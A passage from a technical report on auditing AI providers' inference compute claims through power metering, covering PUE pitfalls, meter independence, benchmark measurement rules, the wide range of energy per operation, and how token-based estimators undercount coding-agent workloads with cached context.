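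Even an accurately reported PUE can mislead, because it counts server fans as computing equipment. The fans do no computing, and Falsafi puts their share of a server's power at 5 to 15 per cent. Suppose a site's servers use 100 megawatts, including 10 for fans, and everything else uses 20. Its PUE is 1.2. If the operator replaces the fans with liquid cooling that uses 4 megawatts outside the servers, the servers' consumption falls to 90 megawatts and the site's total falls from 120 to 114, but the PUE rises to 1.27. A site can therefore have a better PUE than another site that does the same work with less electricity.

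An auditor would also need to know which PUE a provider means. The international standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Data centres key performance indicators* (2026), describes several variants, including a partial PUE, a PUE for mixed-use buildings and a designed PUE, which is a target for a site not yet built or upgraded. To check a claim about one month's inference, the auditor would need a PUE measured in that month, because cooling needs change with the weather.

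### Closeness against trust

The table lists an auditor's options. The sampling rates in the middle three rows come from the studies above, and other equipment will have different rates.

| Meter | What it includes | Sampling | Accuracy | Who normally controls it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-chip counter (Nvidia) | AI chip, its memory and the rest of its board | New reading about every 100 ms; some models sample a quarter of the time | About 5% at steady power | Provider, through the driver |
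| Processor and memory counters | Processors and main memory | 10 times a second | Generally considered good on servers | Provider |
| Server's management computer | Whole server, with fans and supply losses | Once a second | Varies; 1% to 5% for board sensors on two AMD systems | Provider |
| Rack power unit | Everything plugged into it | Once a minute | Depends on the model | Data-centre operator |
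| Billing meter | Whole site | Continuous | 0.2% or 0.5%, by class | Electricity company |

The on-chip counter comes closest to measuring the electricity used for arithmetic alone, but the provider owns everything between the sensor and the auditor. Kimpson and colleagues reject such readings for adversarial audits because they would require tamper-resistant connections and trustworthy monitoring software that do not yet exist. Even the resistor can be tampered with. Yang and colleagues describe how computer hobbyists bypass it so that a board can exceed its power limit. Some of the current then goes unmeasured, so the board reports less power than it draws.

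A meter outside the server is not necessarily independent of the provider. In the study by Latif and colleagues, the rack unit sent its readings over the data centre's network to the operator's management software. A provider that controlled that software could alter the figures without touching the meter. Independence depends on who holds the meter and its data, and securing both is a separate problem.

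A reasonable compromise is for the inspector to control a meter on the feed to each rack or row of racks. The meter sits outside the provider's hardware. It excludes the building's cooling, so the inspector does not need a PUE, but it still counts the electricity used by fans, processors, network equipment and idle chips. The provider's own chip readings could serve as a cross-check. If they added up to far less than the rack's total, the provider would have to explain the difference. Agreement would prove little, because the provider could adjust its readings to match. Whether one customer's share can be isolated from the rest is a separate question.

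Rack-level metering may need new equipment. Baker and colleagues list designing or finding suitable sensors among the unsolved problems of verification. The power units already in racks show that the basic measurement is possible, so the remaining difficulty is probably making the readings trustworthy more than building the electronics.

Kimpson and colleagues assume a perfect meter because random noise averages out over a long enough period. Averaging does not remove a consistent error, so a meter that always reads 1 per cent low will still be 1 per cent low after a year. An audit of any length would therefore need a calibrated meter and periodic checks of its calibration.

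### What existing standards would contribute

Engineers have measured the power of large computers under agreed rules for years, mainly to compare their efficiency. MLPerf Power (Tschand and colleagues) is an industry benchmark for machine-learning systems. In its inference tests, an external analyser measures the power of the entire system. The analyser must be a model approved by the benchmarking body SPEC. A separate computer synchronises its clock with the system being tested, then controls the analyser and records its data. Each measurement lasts at least 60 seconds.

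MLPerf's rules are looser for large training systems. Because attaching analysers to thousands of servers would be impractical, companies submit readings from their own management systems, document their accuracy, and may estimate the power of network switches. A large provider's inference fleet is closer in size to these systems than to the single servers in a typical inference test. An audit that copied MLPerf's method for large systems would rely on the provider's telemetry.

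*TokenPowerBench* (2025) criticises MLPerf Power for requiring expensive instruments and for treating language models like any other machine-learning task. TokenPowerBench itself uses no external meters. *The ML.ENERGY Benchmark* (2025), which compares the energy use of generative models, also measures in software, using the Zeus library. According to *Kareus* (2026), Zeus takes its data from NVML, and a measurement must run for about five seconds before it settles. These tools suit researchers looking for the most efficient settings, but they offer little protection against a provider with a reason to deceive.

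The rules most useful to an auditor come from supercomputing. The Green500 ranks supercomputers by operations per unit of energy, and EE HPC WG's *Energy Efficient High Performance Computing Power Measurement Methodology* defines three quality levels for its measurements:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meter error | Up to 5% | Up to 2% | Up to 1%, or a billing-grade meter |
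| Method | Power, at least once a second | Power, at least once a second | Continuous energy total |
| Share of the computing servers | From about a tenth | From about an eighth | All |
| Other equipment in use | Network measured or estimated | Measured or estimated | Measured |

Level 3 is the natural starting point for an audit, because measuring only part of a machine and scaling up is risky even when everyone is honest. In a study of eight supercomputer centres, EE HPC WG researchers found that the rules of the time let results vary by up to 20 per cent depending on when people measured, and by a further 10 to 15 per cent because they measured too few servers. The group has since tightened the rules. If an inspector could meter only some racks, the requirement to choose them at random would still apply, and the inspector would choose them.

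If a Green500 measurement includes equipment that the test did not use, the submitter may list that equipment but may not subtract an estimate of its power. This rule would also apply to audits. Kimpson and colleagues reach a similar position, because the provider could hide work in whatever the auditor subtracts.

Other rules would have to change. The Green500 and MLPerf both focus on the test run, whereas an audit has to cover every hour, including those in which the provider says its machines were idle. An audit would also have to reverse the treatment of estimates. When Green500 submitters cannot measure some equipment, they must assume it draws its maximum rated power, which lowers their efficiency score. In an audit that checks a ceiling on computing, the same assumption would help the provider, because the more energy the auditor attributes to switches and storage, the more undeclared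 computing could go unnoticed in the total.

The Green500 rules also allow several less accurate meters to replace one more accurate meter. Four meters with an error of 2 per cent, each covering a quarter of the machine, count as one with an error of 1 per cent, on the assumption that their errors are unrelated. An auditor should not make that assumption, because meters from the same factory may err in the same direction, and meters that someone has tampered with almost certainly will.

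It is unclear how much work Level 3 would be for a commercial provider. Bates, Feng and colleagues (2021) report in *Status of L1/L2/L3 Submissions* that 318 of the 500 power figures in the June 2021 list were derived rather than measured, and only 14 met Level 3. The Swiss national supercomputing centre told them that Level 3 was no harder than the other levels, but a Fujitsu plant found that it required too much of its infrastructure. Size may also be an obstacle. The most efficient machine in TOP500's *Green500 June 2026* (2026) drew 46 kilowatts, about as much as five or six of the H100 servers.

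## How are joules converted into operations, and how wide is the range?

An auditor converts a meter reading into a count of operations by dividing the reading by the energy used per operation, measured in picojoules (trillionths of a joule). In published measurements of AI chips, the energy per operation ranges from less than 1 picojoule to more than 100. It depends on the chip and the numbers being multiplied, but most of all on how much energy is used for things other than arithmetic.

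### The power model

Kimpson and colleagues start from the standard equation for the power of a digital chip and reduce it to

*P* = *rF* + *P*<sub>0</sub>

where *P* is power in watts, *F* is the number of operations per second and *r* is the energy that each operation adds. *P*<sub>0</sub> is overhead, the power that the chip draws whether or not it computes, for instance because current leaks through its transistors. An idle A100 in their tests drew between 63 and 96 watts, with the highest reading just after heavy work.

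Suppose *r* is 1 picojoule and the overhead is 80 watts. At 200 trillion operations per second, the chip draws 280 watts, or 1.4 picojoules per operation. At 2 trillion, it draws 82 watts, or 41 picojoules per operation. Each additional operation uses 1 picojoule in both cases, but an auditor who divides total energy by total operations gets an average that depends heavily on how busy the chip was.

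Even *r* is not a constant of the chip. Kimpson and colleagues break it down into four factors:

- **Number format.** Chips can store a number in 32, 16 or 8 bits, and arithmetic on fewer bits switches fewer circuits.
- **Data values.** A transistor uses energy mainly when it changes state, so multiplying zeros over and over costs less than multiplying numbers whose bits keep flipping.
- **Memory traffic.** Fetching a number from the chip's main memory takes about a hundred times as much energy as fetching it from memory beside the arithmetic units.
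- **Voltage.** Energy per operation rises with the square of the voltage, which the chip raises when it runs at a faster clock speed.

The provider controls all four, and a power meter measures only their combined effect. A small amount of computing at high energy per operation can therefore produce the same reading as a large amount at low energy per operation.

### The A100 experiment

To find out how far *r* can vary, Kimpson and colleagues multiplied two 2,048-by-2,048 matrices on an A100. Each multiplication takes about 17 billion operations, a count that follows from the size of the matrices. They tried five number formats, six patterns of data and two arrangements of memory, for 60 combinations. The data ranged from all zeros to a checkerboard designed to flip every bit at each step. In one memory arrangement the chip reused a single pair of matrices, and in the other it rotated through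 eight pairs so that it had to keep fetching them.

Of the combinations tested, all-zero 8-bit integers used the least energy, at 0.786 picojoules per operation, and the checkerboard in 32-bit numbers used the most, at 19.5 picojoules, about 25 times as much. In fp16, a 16-bit format common in AI, the range was 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules. When the researchers varied one factor and held the others fixed, the number format changed the energy by a factor of 13.5, the data values by 1.88 and the memory arrangement by only 1.04.

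They could not measure the effect of voltage because their cluster did not let them set the clock speed. They assume a factor of about 1.5, based on the usual voltage range of modern chips. If that is right, a provider free to choose its clock speed could widen the twofold range within fp16 towards threefold. In *Joule is FLOP*, Liu, Mo and colleagues (2026) measured the voltage curve of Nvidia's newer B200 and found it flat at low clock speeds and steep near the maximum. Slowing such a chip therefore saves energy per operation only until the voltage stops falling.

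Differences between individual chips matter much less. Kimpson and colleagues tested three more A100s of the same model and got limits that agreed to within 2 or 3 per cent. The gap between generations is larger. The H800, a variant of the H100, performs about 1.5 times as many 16-bit operations per unit of energy as the A100, according to *Dissecting the NVIDIA Hopper Architecture through Microbenchmarking and Multiple Level Analysis* (2025). An auditor therefore needs an inventory of the chips behind the meter before converting joules into operations.

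### What a reading of 6.1 gigawatt-hours could mean

If a provider claims 10²⁵ fp16 operations on A100s, those operations need 1.1 × 10¹³ joules, or 3.1 gigawatt-hours (GWh), at 1.10 picojoules each. At 2.19 picojoules each, they need 6.1 GWh. These figures already include the overhead of a busy chip, because the experiment's energy per operation is all the energy used divided by the number of operations.

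If the chips' meters show 6.1 GWh, the provider may have performed 10²⁵ operations, or 2 × 10²⁵ operations that each used half as much energy. If it claimed to have performed at most 10²⁵, the reading would not disprove the claim, even though the true total could be twice that.

The range is probably narrower for honest work. Its low end comes from multiplying matrices full of zeros, which produces nothing useful. Multiplying random numbers, including ones chosen to resemble a model's own data, uses nearly as much energy as multiplying the checkerboard, so real fp16 multiplication should be near the top of the range.

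If the auditor does not know the format, the range widens at both ends. At 19.5 picojoules per operation, 6.1 GWh is enough for 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations, and at 0.786 it is enough for 2.8 × 10²⁵. But learning the format helps less than these figures suggest. Kimpson and colleagues also tested a layer from a real language model, converted to 8-bit integers and fed with real text. Each additional operation used 2.5 picojoules in one version of the test and 3.2 in another, more than in any of the fp16 multiplications, although 8-bit arithmetic is supposed to use less energy. The layer still computed attention in 16 bits and had to apply scaling factors to its numbers, which may explain much of the difference.

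All these figures are for the chip alone. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites measurements from Google's own services in which total energy, including host computers, idle capacity and building overhead, was about 1.7 times what the active AI chips used. At that ratio, a site's meter would record about 10 GWh for 6.1 GWh of chip energy.

### Where a single figure works fairly well

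For large matrix multiplications of a known kind, a fixed number of joules per operation is a reasonable approximation. Liu and colleagues tested this on the B200 and found an average error of 5.9 per cent and a maximum of 25 per cent. Their inputs were random numbers from the same distribution, so the test did not cover data that a provider might choose to save energy.

A model that counts each kind of data transfer inside the chip and adjusts for voltage reduced the average error to 0.7 per cent. But the counts come from the chip's own performance counters, so the extra precision doesn't help an auditor who distrusts the provider.

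Even in these calculations, moving data accounted for 17.9 per cent of the energy when the chip ran a standard software library. Liu and colleagues reorganised the program without changing the arithmetic and cut the total energy by about 5.5 per cent. A provider could make a similar improvement in a routine software update, and an auditor who kept using the old conversion would then undercount the provider's operations.

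Heavy multiplication also tends to push a chip to its power limit, which was 1,000 watts for the B200 in these tests. The chip then lowers its clock speed to stay within the limit. A meter shows about 1,000 watts whichever program is running, but a more efficient program performs more operations per second, so a steady reading at the limit does not imply a constant rate of computing.

Prefill consists largely of this kind of multiplication. An auditor could convert the energy used for prefill into operations with moderate confidence if the meter could separate it from the energy used for decoding.

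### Why decoding is harder

During decoding, the chip spends much of its energy fetching numbers from memory. Llama 3.1 8B has about 16 gigabytes of weights in a 16-bit format, and each decode step reads all of them. For a single user, the step performs about 16 billion operations, or one per byte of weights. With 64 users in the batch, the chip still reads the weights only once, so it performs 64 operations per byte. In the A100 experiment, the chip can perform nearly 700 operations for each byte of the matrices it multiplies, which is why the memory arrangement made so little difference there. Kimpson and colleagues expect the difference to grow substantially when memory traffic limits the work.

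Batching does not let requests share reads of the KV cache, because each request has its own. In Llama 3.1 8B, each token of context adds about 131 kilobytes to the cache and half a million operations to each decode step, or four operations per byte, however many users share the chip. At 119,000 tokens of context, the median in Zhu and colleagues' trace of coding agents, the chip would read about 16 gigabytes of cache to generate one token, roughly the size of the model's weights.

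Niu, Sencer and colleagues (2026), in *The Token-Energy Law of LLM Decode*, express this as a formula:

energy per token ≈ *c* + *αW*/*B* + *βK* + *pτ*

*W* is the size of the weights, *B* the number of requests in the batch, *K* the size of one request's cache and *τ* the decoding time per token. The other four terms are constants that the researchers fitted to measurements. The formula predicted average energy to within 3.73 per cent for three models on two generations of Nvidia chips, in settings the researchers had not used for fitting.

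This is encouraging for an audit in which the provider cooperates. But the constants hold only for one model on one combination of hardware and software, and the batch sizes, context lengths and decoding times have to come from the provider's logs. The formula also has no term that counts operations. It works because energy in decoding varies with bytes and time.

Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues modelled inference energy as a fixed amount of energy for each floating-point operation plus another for each number read from or written to memory. Across 13 models on H100 chips, the best-fitting values were 1.86 and 4.317 picojoules respectively. These look physically plausible, but the resulting predictions were wrong by 39 per cent on average. The researchers' preferred formula has separate terms for prefill, for reading the cache and for each new token, and it reduces the average error to 12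 per cent. To use it, an auditor would have to know the model's architecture and the length of every request.

### How far serving measurements spread

Larger batches greatly reduce the energy used per operation. Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026), in *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, measured a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on one Nvidia B300 chip with a context of about 16,000 tokens. Each token used 994 millijoules with one user and 347 with sixteen. The model needs about 7.2 billion operations per token at that context length, so each operation used 138 picojoules with one user and 48 with sixteen. They estimate that the arithmetic itself accounts for only about 0.12 picojoules per operation. Going from one user to sixteen raised output more than fivefold, from 445 to 2,346 tokens per second, while the chip's power less than doubled, from 461 to 869 watts.

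Both researchers work for Exstill, a start-up designing a competing chip, and Nvidia's hardware is least efficient when running a small model for few users. They estimate that carefully tuned software would roughly halve the gap between the B300 and their own design. The B300's energy per operation would still be more than ten times the A100's highest figure for fp16.

Large, busy services use much less energy per operation. Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do the Joules Go?*, measured 46 models in 1,858 configurations on H100 and B200 chips and found that larger batches could cut energy per token by a factor of three to five. One of the models, Qwen 3 32B, used 0.151 joules per token in ordinary conversation, with up to 512 requests in a batch. On reasoning problems it used 0.312 joules per token, because the long answers filled the memory and limited the batch to 128. At two operations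 per parameter per token, these figures come to 2.4 and 4.9 picojoules per operation. Both are somewhat too high because they leave out the operations used for attention and prefill.

The table shows how much energy 10²⁵ operations would take at each rate.

| Work | Chip | Picojoules per operation | GWh for 10²⁵ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit matrices of zeros (Kimpson and colleagues) | A100 | 0.79 | 2.2 |
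| fp16 matrices (Kimpson and colleagues) | A100 | 1.10–2.19 | 3.1–6.1 |
| Qwen 3 32B, conversation (Chung and colleagues) | B200 | 2.4 | 6.6 |
| Qwen 3 32B, reasoning (Chung and colleagues) | B200 | 4.9 | 14 |
| 32-bit checkerboard (Kimpson and colleagues) | A100 | 19.5 | 54 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, sixteen users (Manohararajah and Thangarasa) | B300 | 48 | 134 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, one user (Manohararajah and Thangarasa) | B300 | 138 | 383 |

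The newest chip has the worst figures here, which says more about how the researchers used it than about its design.

Request length widens the range further. In the measurements that Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues used, the best combination of input and output length gave about 33 times as many output tokens per joule as the worst. Part of this difference comes from real arithmetic, because prefill for a long prompt takes the same computation however short the answer is. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* describes a similar effect, in which each request has a fixed energy overhead that a longer answer spreads over more tokens.

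Model design also affects the energy used per operation. Chung and colleagues compared Qwen 3 32B with a mixture-of-experts model of similar total size that uses only about 3 billion parameters per token. The second model needs roughly a tenth of the operations per token, but its energy per token was only 3.56 times lower, so each operation used about three times as much energy. If a provider switched to such a model, an auditor using the old rate would estimate about three times as many operations as the provider had performed.

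The laboratory rankings also do not always hold in service. In the A100 experiment, computing with fewer bits used less energy, but Chung and colleagues found that 8-bit versions of models used 13 to 56 per cent more energy than 16-bit versions in batches of 8 to 16, and usually used less only in batches above about 64. Newer chips are not always more efficient either. When both chips had to meet the same response time, the B200 typically used 35 per cent less energy per token than the H100, but individual results ranged from 82 per cent less to 53 per cent more.

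### Floors hold up better than ceilings

This spread affects the two tests for a false claim very differently. To refute a claimed minimum number of operations, an auditor needs the lowest energy an operation can take. That energy depends mostly on the chip, and a laboratory can measure it. If a provider claims at least 10²⁵ fp16 operations on A100s and the chips used only 2 GWh, the claim is false, no matter how efficiently the provider served its customers.

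To refute a provider's claim that its compute stayed below a ceiling, an auditor has to assume the highest plausible energy per operation. That figure has no natural limit for inference, because a chip that waits for users all day draws power while performing few operations, even if the provider is doing nothing wrong. An auditor who allowed for the least efficient service in the table could not reject a claimed ceiling of 10²⁵ operations until the chips had used 383 GWh. At 2 picojoules per operation, that much energy is enough for about 70 times the ceiling. Regulators are more likely to care about ceilings than floors, so the auditor needs some way to establish how efficiently the chips were working.

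### Three ways to account for the total

Baker and colleagues recognise that physical measurements are hard to convert into a rate of computation, partly because utilisation can range from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent. In an appendix on compute accounting, they propose three approaches. Each compares an estimate of all the computing at a site with the amount that the declared work accounts for, and relies on a separate check that the declared work ran.

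One approach avoids converting joules altogether. Meters show only which chips were active and for how long, and the auditor calculates how many of those hours the declared work explains:

chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × assumed utilisation)

Suppose 1,000 A100s are active for 30 days, or 720,000 chip-hours, and the auditor assumes 50 per cent utilisation. Declaring 4 × 10²³ operations would account for about 712,000 of those hours. But if the chips spent the month decoding at 5 per cent utilisation, an honest provider would declare only 4 × 10²² operations, and 90 per cent of its chip-hours would look suspicious. If the auditor assumed 5 per cent instead, a provider that could secretly reach 50 per cent would finish its declared work in a tenth of the time and have the remaining hours free for undeclared work.

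Baker and colleagues would set the assumed utilisation by looking at similar workloads and modelling what the hardware can achieve. They also suggest that the verifier could help honest providers reach it. Such help seems less practical for inference than for training, because a service that answers quickly often has to run small batches, and engineering help cannot increase the number of users during quiet hours.

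The second approach does convert energy to operations. The auditor multiplies power by an estimate of operations per joule, adds up the result over the period, and caps the ratio of executed to required operations that the provider may claim. Baker and colleagues consider this easier for inference than for training, because the two counts are equal by default. Cache misses weaken that assumption, but low efficiency is a bigger problem. To avoid missing hidden work, the auditor has to assume that the chips were efficient. If the auditor assumed 2 picojoules per operation, a service that really used 50 would seem to have done 25 times its declared work.

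They suggest modelling each chip by assuming its user wants as many operations per second as power and temperature allow. They concede that some users have good reason to give up throughput for faster responses, as chatbots and coding assistants routinely do.

The conversion may also yield only what they call a "menu of options", in which the same reading could correspond to one number of operations for one kind of work and a different number for another. A provider with varied hardware could exploit this. In their example, one server can do 100 operations of task A or 200 of task B with the same energy, and a second server can do 200 of A or 100 of B. The provider declares 100 of A on the first server and 100 of B on the second, but runs 200 of B on the first and 200 of A on the second. It has then done twice as much of each task as it declared. They propose accepting only declarations of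 efficient hardware use, which again disadvantages honest but inefficient services.

The third approach compares the site's power use with that of a reference run. The verifier runs the declared work on trusted hardware of the same kind, records how its power rises and falls, and counts the hours at the site that match this signature. In principle, this works even if the service is inefficient, because the reference run would be equally inefficient. However, the reference run has to reproduce the right conditions, which for inference include the batch sizes and context lengths of real traffic. A provider might also compress its declared work into fewer hours while imitating the expected pattern, and Baker and colleagues say researchers still need to find out how feasible this is.

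They suggest using power signatures to support the count of chip-hours, since an unfamiliar power pattern might reveal a provider that has found a way to exceed the assumed utilisation. For inference, this combination looks more workable than a direct conversion because the auditor can measure the declared service's efficiency instead of assuming it. However, the auditor needs access to the model and to records of its traffic, which a meter alone does not provide.

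## How much of an agent's work do token counts leave out?

Outsiders usually estimate inference from tokens, because providers report tokens and bill by them. Critics object that such estimates miss most of what agents do. *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI* (Bahi, Ourici and Gasmi, 2026) puts the energy of an agent's task at one to several orders of magnitude above that of a single pass through the model, depending on the number of model and tool calls. That range comes from published estimates, not new measurements. Newer evidence supports a narrower claim. Most of the tokens an agent processes appear in usage records, but a common kind of estimator leaves out the largest class of them, and the formulas that include it haven't been tested at the context lengths agents use.

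### From output tokens to energy

Rincé and Banse (2025), in *EcoLogits*, describe an open-source package that estimates the energy use and environmental impact of requests to commercial AI services. Etalab's *environmental footprint*, a documentation page for a French government gateway that uses the package, lists its inputs: the model's size, the number of output tokens, the time the request took and the electricity mix. In version 0.11.1, the chips' energy for each output token, in watt-hours, is

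(1.167 × 10⁻⁶ × e<sup>−0.0112*B*</sup> × *N* + 4.05 × 10⁻⁵) × *G*

where *N* is the number of active parameters in billions, *B* the number of requests in a batch, which the package sets at 64, and *G* the number of chips needed to hold the model. The constants come from benchmarks of decoding. For a model with 8 billion parameters on one chip, the formula gives 0.16 joules per token. The package then adds a share of the server's other power and multiplies by the PUE. For closed models, Rincé and Banse have to guess the number of parameters and the hardware.

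This formula omits input tokens, so it assigns a 500-token answer the same chip energy whether the prompt was a short question or a whole code repository. Other estimators include input. Scope3's published method for estimating AI's energy use, for example, calculates separate processing times for input and output tokens. But its time per output token depends only on the model's size and the chip's memory speed, so a long context does not slow decoding in its estimates.

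### What a coding agent reads and writes

The most detailed test of these methods on an agent comes from Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues (2026), in *Re-Reading Is Not Free*. They analysed ten weeks of logs from one engineer at an industrial research company who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The logs cover 42 sessions, 752 tasks and 3,723 model calls by the main agent. For each call, Anthropic's service reports four classes of token:

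| Class | What happens to the tokens | Tokens (millions) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cache read | Model reuses stored results | 940.5 | 94.75% |
| Cache write | Model processes new input and stores the results | 48.3 | 4.87% |
| Output | Model generates them | 3.6 | 0.36% |
| Uncached input | Model processes new input | 0.2 | 0.02% |

The total of 0.99 billion counts the same text again each time a call re-reads it.

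EcoLogits uses only the output row. Adding the field the service labels "input" would raise coverage to 0.38 per cent of tokens, because the service counts nearly all new input as cache writes.

Vartziotis and colleagues caution that other assistants may have a different mix, but a larger trace from Zhu and colleagues suggests that the mix they found is typical. In that trace, the 43 developers' agents, whether from Anthropic or OpenAI, read about 281 cached tokens for every token they wrote, compared with 260 for the single engineer.

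Cached context builds up more over a session than within a task. Average cache reads per call rose from 70,000 tokens in the first tenth of a long session to 372,000 in the last, but only 1.4-fold within a task. The same small request therefore uses more compute late in a long session than in a new one, which complicates any claim about the compute used for an average task.

### One request, step by step

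Vartziotis and colleagues picked the call closest to the medians of their trace. It ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, with 804 tokens of new input, 153,355 cached tokens and 389 tokens of output. EcoLogits estimates that the call used 0.71 watt-hours, including server and building overhead. The researchers' own formula gives 0.66 watt-hours if cached tokens use no energy, 11.5 if the model reads them while decoding, and 30.1 if it processes them all again.

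The jump from 0.66 to 11.5 comes mainly from reading stored keys and values. To write each of the 389 tokens, the model reads the entries for about 154,000 earlier tokens, or 60 million entries in all. Anthropic does not disclose Sonnet's architecture, so the researchers infer the size of an entry from a guess that the model has between 44 and 132 billion active parameters. At 44 billion, an entry takes up about 290 kilobytes, and the chips read about 17 terabytes in total.

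In laboratory tests on a chip of the H100's generation, reading one bit from main memory took 11.68 picojoules. At that rate, reading 17 terabytes takes about 0.45 watt-hours. The formula multiplies this by two correction factors, one for inefficient use of memory and one for overhead in attention. For a model of this size, the product of the two factors is about 8, which raises the energy to 3.7 watt-hours. At the upper guess, the chips read less than 50 per cent more data, but the product of the factors is about 33, so the result is about 21 watt-hours. The 11.5 is the geometric mean of the totals at the two guesses.

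Most of the energy in the estimate therefore comes from the correction factors. In *From Tokens to Watt-hours*, Vartziotis, Kosteli and colleagues (2026) fitted these factors to measurements from *From Prompts to Power* (2025), a study of the energy that open models use per prompt. Their formula came within 5 to 27 per cent of the measured energy for models of 8 to 72 billion parameters, on requests with 500 tokens in and 500 out. The Sonnet request has a context about 300 times as long, and the upper guess at Sonnet's size is outside the fitted range. Vartziotis and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has validated their formula or EcoLogits against metered energy at such long contexts.

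An inference compute claim concerns operations, which are easier to calculate for this request. At the lower guess, the assumed model has about 70 layers and a width of 7,200. The rule of two operations per parameter and the usual formula for attention then give these counts:

| What the count includes | Operations |
|---|---|
| Output tokens, parameters only | 3.4 × 10¹³ |
| New input and output, parameters only | 1.0 × 10¹⁴ |
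| New input and output, with attention to the whole context | 4.8 × 10¹⁴ |
| All tokens as if new, parameters only | 1.4 × 10¹⁶ |

The count that includes compute for attention is the most realistic, unless Sonnet attends to only part of its context. Measured against it, counting only output tokens gives a figure 14 times too low, and treating every reported token as new gives one 28 times too high. An auditor who noticed that cached tokens were missing and added them as if they were new would therefore make a larger error than one who counted only output.

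### How far to trust the 25-fold gap

For the whole ten weeks, including subagents as recorded in the main logs, the researchers' cache-aware formula gives 248 kilowatt-hours and EcoLogits gives 9.9, a 25-fold gap. Cached tokens explain only part of it. If they are assigned no energy, the formula gives 36.8 kilowatt-hours, or 3.7 times the EcoLogits figure. Counting their energy multiplies the estimate by another 6.7.

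Vartziotis and colleagues then changed one assumption at a time, starting from the lower guesses at model size:

| Assumption | Cache-aware total (kWh) | Multiple of EcoLogits |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 105 | 14.5 |
| Wider cache entries | 700 | 97 |
| Upper guesses at model size | 585 | 43 |
| Cached tokens processed as new | 232 | 32 |
| Every task in a new session | 43 | 5.9 |
| Cache reads at 26 picojoules per bit | 33 | 4.6 |
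| Cached tokens free | 18.5 | 2.6 |
| No memory energy for reading context | 10.1 | 1.4 |

Batch size barely matters in this formula, since going from 4 requests to 64 lowers the total only from 115 to 102 kilowatt-hours.

No single change brings the two estimators together, so the direction of the gap looks secure. Its size does not look secure, because several assumptions could be wrong at once, and the most influential ones concern the term that accounts for 90 per cent of the estimated energy before building overhead. The "wider entries" row reflects a mismatch in that term. The original fit assumed cache entries as wide as the vectors that pass between the model's layers. Many current models store much narrower entries, and the newer study uses these but keeps the old correction factors.

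The row with 26 picojoules per bit is a useful check because an H100 uses that much, for the whole board, when it draws its full 700 watts and reads memory at top speed. The formula implies 27 picojoules for Anthropic's small Haiku model, 96 for Sonnet and 157 for the large Opus. It is hard to see why fetching a bit should take about six times as much energy for Opus as for Haiku, unless the software reads much of the cache more than once. If it does, the total falls only to 98 kilowatt-hours, not to 33. The researchers place their figures at or towards the high end of what is plausible.

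The formula also uses six operations per parameter for each token, the usual figure for training, while inference needs about two. Correcting this would lower the total estimate by about 4 per cent at most, because arithmetic makes up so little of it.

There is better evidence that cached tokens require computation than there is for how much they require. Vartziotis and colleagues ran three open models on H100 chips with contexts of up to 93,000 tokens and found that the time per output token rose almost linearly with context length. They sent each prompt twice so that the second run could use the cache. In the two models where this worked, prefill in the second run took at most 9 per cent of the time it took in the first, but the median decoding time per token stayed within 2 per cent of the first run's.

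That experiment measured time, not energy. *Repeating Work Can Lower Energy per Successful Goal in LLM Agents* (2026) measured the energy of single calls to a 30-billion-parameter model on Nvidia's GB10, a chip for desktop machines. With a cached context, a call used about 0.0023 joules more for each additional token of context. Without a cache, the energy per call grew much faster, with the square of the context length. So a meter does register the energy used for cached tokens, though the longest context in that test was only about a fifth as long as the Sonnet request's.

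### A second formula for the same cost

The formula that Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues prefer, which they call the SIMPLE law, leads to a similar result from a different set of measurements. For Llama 3.1 8B on an H100, their coefficients give

energy in joules ≈ 0.0178 × new input + 0.0000341 × output × context + 0.0246 × output

with all lengths in tokens and the context taken at its average length during decoding. Cached tokens drop out of the first term, which covers prefill, but remain in the second, which covers cache reads.

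They applied the law to the median request in a study of GitHub Copilot's coding agent by Banruo Liu and others. That request had 68,000 tokens of context, 63,000 of them cached, and 247 tokens of output. Without a cache, it would take 1,788 joules. Caching removes 93 per cent of the prefill energy and lowers the total to 669 joules, 86 per cent of which is used to read the cache. A request with the same 5,000 new tokens but no earlier context would take 138 joules.

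The law can also serve as an independent check on EcoLogits. The table compares the two formulas for chip energy on the same 8-billion-parameter model.

| Request | New input | Cached | Output | EcoLogits (joules) | SIMPLE law (joules) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short chat | 1,000 | 0 | 100 | 16 | 24 |
| Copilot median | 5,000 | 63,000 | 247 | 40 | 669 |
| Typical Claude Code request | 804 | 153,355 | 389 | 63 | 2,072 |

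The estimates are reasonably close for a chat, which may be why the omission of input drew little attention, but they differ by factors of 17 and 33 for the agents' requests. Part of this gap comes from EcoLogits' assumption that 64 requests are batched together. In Llama 3.1 8B, the cache for 154,000 tokens fills about 20 gigabytes, so an H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory has room for the model and only three such requests.

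The law also agrees fairly well with the formula of Vartziotis and colleagues for a small model. For the last request in the table, the law puts the energy of cache reads at about 2,050 joules, while the formula gives about 1,530 and the full-power rate of 26 picojoules per bit gives 1,640. The large disagreements arise when the formula's correction factors grow with model size. This suggests that a gap of more than tenfold is realistic for long-context requests, but that the highest estimates for large models are suspect.

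Both formulas extrapolate, however. Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues fitted theirs to inputs of no more than 4,096 tokens, on models with up to 9 billion parameters, each running on one chip. They did not cover mixture-of-experts models or services that spread a model across several chips. When they refitted the basic formula from *From Tokens to Watt-hours* to their data, its average error was 38 per cent, about three times that of their own formula.

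No fixed number of joules per token can be right for both chats and agents. Writing one more token takes 2.35 joules in the Copilot request and 0.20 joules in the request without earlier context, an almost twelvefold difference, but the two tokens look identical in a usage record. This conclusion does not depend much on the law's exact coefficients.

### Subagents and duplicate records

Estimators can also go wrong because they start from incomplete token counts. In the logs that Vartziotis and colleagues studied, the main agent handed 123 subtasks to subagents. When a subagent finishes, the main log records a token count that covers only its last model call. One subagent made eight calls that read 284,186 cached tokens in total, but the main log recorded only the 54,079 from the final call. For the 106 subtasks with a count in the main log, those counts added up to 6.0 million tokens, while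 the counts in the subagents' own logs added up to 59.8 million.

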